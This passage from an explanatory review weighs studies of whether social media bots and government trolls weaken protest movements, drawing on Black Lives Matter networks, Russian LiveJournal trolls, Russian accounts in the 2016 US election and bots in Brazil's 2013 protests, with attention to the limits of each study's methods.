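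In the communities, the difference between supporters and others could be due to chance at all three thresholds. In personal networks, it could also be due to chance when the researchers count only retweets about the movement, although that check covers just 714 people. The claim that bots hurt supporters most therefore depends on one of the two measures and one way of counting ties.

#### What counts as a tie

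A tie in this study is a retweet or quote between two accounts on 1 or 2 September. This definition excludes activists who organise marches together but did not retweet or quote each other on those days, and includes strangers who shared each other's jokes.

The June data contain only tweets about the protests, but the main September data contain everything the accounts tweeted. The researchers collected the wider September data to see whether people stayed in touch after the subject faded, but the difference makes the two dates hard to compare. Among the people they could track, average clustering in personal networks was 0.055 in June and 0.112 in September, so the typical network did not break up. Contact with bots was mostly associated with a smaller increase in clustering.

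The analysis of personal networks also covers only 3,291 of the 27,221 people in the core, because the researchers needed users who were active in May, June and September. It therefore excludes anyone who quit Twitter after heavy abuse, and would underestimate the harm if bots drive people away altogether.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Contact with bots is not random. Suppose heated communities attract many bots and lose 40 percent of their ties when the news moves on, while calm communities attract few bots and lose 10 percent. Communities with many bots would then lose four times as large a share of their ties, even if the bots had no effect on anybody. The controls in the Black Lives Matter study include a community's size, its earlier density and how active its members were, but none of them measures how heated the conversation was.

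Detection errors could produce the same pattern. Suppose a volunteer posts about marches 200 times a day and the detectors flag her as a bot. The study removes her from the network of people and counts her followers' links to her as contact with a bot. When the marches end, she posts less, and the followers who had gathered around her stop retweeting one another. The data then show contact with a bot followed by a loss of ties, although no bot was involved.

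The researchers guarded against false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree and repeating the analysis at stricter thresholds. But the base-rate problem described earlier remains, because neither study reports a hand-checked sample of flagged accounts from the protests.

Neither study identifies who ran the bots, so neither can show what government bots did. Some bots probably belonged to the protesters. Extinction Rebellion activists ran one called @xr_bot, which Twitter had suspended by the time the researchers collected their data in late 2022. A spam account selling followers, a newspaper's automatic feed and a hostile state's network count equally as bots in these analyses, although there is no reason to expect them to affect activists in the same way.

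A better test would be possible if a platform removed a bot network overnight. Researchers could then compare communities that lost many bots with similar communities that lost few. If bots weaken the ties between people, the communities that lost many should recover faster. The removal date would have to depend on the platform's investigation, not on events in the communities.

Flooding would be easier to test in an experiment. Researchers could show volunteers a mock hashtag page, mix in junk posts for a randomly chosen half, and record how many found where a march began and how long they took. Eady and colleagues point out that ethics and the law prevent researchers from randomly assigning real propaganda to voters during a campaign. A mock page avoids that problem, but it can't reproduce the fear and urgency of a real protest.

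### Trolls who changed the subject

The clearest evidence that a government's accounts can alter a conversation comes from a study of human trolls rather than bots. In *Dictators in the Spotlight*, Sobolev (2019) studied several hundred Russian trolls who posted on the blogging platform LiveJournal in 2014 and 2015. Investigative journalists had published a leaked list of their accounts, so he did not have to guess which ones were fake. He collected about 80,000 discussion threads where the trolls had commented.

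Discussions change subject even without trolls, so Sobolev first estimated how each thread would have developed on its own. He then compared its subjects just before and just after a troll's comment. The troll probably caused any abrupt change at that moment, because slower influences, such as the day's news or the kind of people in the thread, have no time to change. The method fails if trolls tend to arrive just as a conversation is changing subject.

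The trolls steered discussions away from politically charged subjects but did not get people to take up pro-government ones. This result would be expected from flooding and distraction, which can make readers lose track of an argument without persuading them of anything. Research on China's 50-cent commentators lacked this kind of evidence.

The trolls had no apparent effect on discussions of slow growth, unemployment or rising prices. This may be because people know what they pay for food and whether they have a job, so they do not need the internet to remind them. If so, distraction should work better against a protest over a distant event than against one over the cost of living.

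Changing the subject of a thread does not necessarily stop a protest. The people who commented on LiveJournal may have later discussed the same grievances with their friends.

### Whether people protest

Eady and colleagues came closest to measuring political action by people whose exposure to fake accounts was known. They compared each respondent's views and preferred candidate in spring 2016 with those just before the election, and then with the respondent's vote. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian accounts and changes in views on eight policy issues or in how polarised people thought the candidates were.

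A study can find no significant relationship because it is too small, so the researchers also calculated how large an effect the data could rule out. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could rule out a relationship of more than 0.2 standard deviations, which is about enough to move someone from the middle of the population to the 58th percentile. Their best estimate of the change in support for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

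One of the study's measures also counted people who switched to a minor candidate or stayed at home, and it showed no benefit to Trump either. This is relevant to protests because much of what a government wants from bots is to keep the other side's supporters at home. But the exposed group consisted largely of committed Republicans, who did not support Trump's opponent in the first place. The study is weaker evidence of what would happen if hostile accounts reached a movement's own supporters in large numbers, as they did under #YaMeCanse.

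Voting also differs from protesting because ballots are secret, so voters have little to fear from being in a minority. In Kuran's model, by contrast, people join a movement only if they expect enough others to join. Fake accounts could therefore discourage people from protesting even if they cannot change how people vote.

Sobolev has evidence that an apparent show of support for a government can discourage protest, although it comes from a street rally rather than from bots. In 2012, during the protests that followed Russia's parliamentary elections, Vladimir Putin's supporters held a huge rally in Moscow. Sobolev compared cities that could receive Echo of Moscow, an independent radio station, with similar cities that could not. The rally discouraged further protest significantly more in the cities that received the station.

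Sobolev argues that people in those cities believed the station's reports because it was independent. They knew the government could pay or pressure people to attend rallies. But filling the streets is so expensive that an unpopular ruler would spend the money on something else, so even a partly staged rally was a sign that Putin had real support.

Fake accounts are so cheap that an unpopular ruler can afford as many as a popular one. By Sobolev's reasoning, people who recognise the accounts as bots should therefore learn nothing from them about the government's popularity.

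Bots can also work in a movement's favour. Salge (2018), in *Understanding Bots in Social Movements*, found bots among the most central accounts in the Twitter network of Brazil's 2013 protests against corruption. They mentioned other users and combined the movement's hashtags with unrelated ones, which carried its messages to people outside it. Salge also reports an experiment by Savage and colleagues (2016), who built bots to call volunteers to action. More than 80 percent of the people they contacted responded. However, replying to a message takes only a few seconds, so the response rate is weak evidence of how many people would give up an afternoon or risk arrest.

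To measure how bots affect protest turnout, researchers would need to compare the number of marchers in places that had similar grievances and politics but differed in their exposure to bots. That difference would have to be accidental, as it was between Russian cities that could and could not hear the radio station Echo of Moscow. A bot campaign in one language might create such a difference in a country where neighbouring towns speak different languages, as long as the government had not chosen the language because it expected trouble in the towns that speak it.
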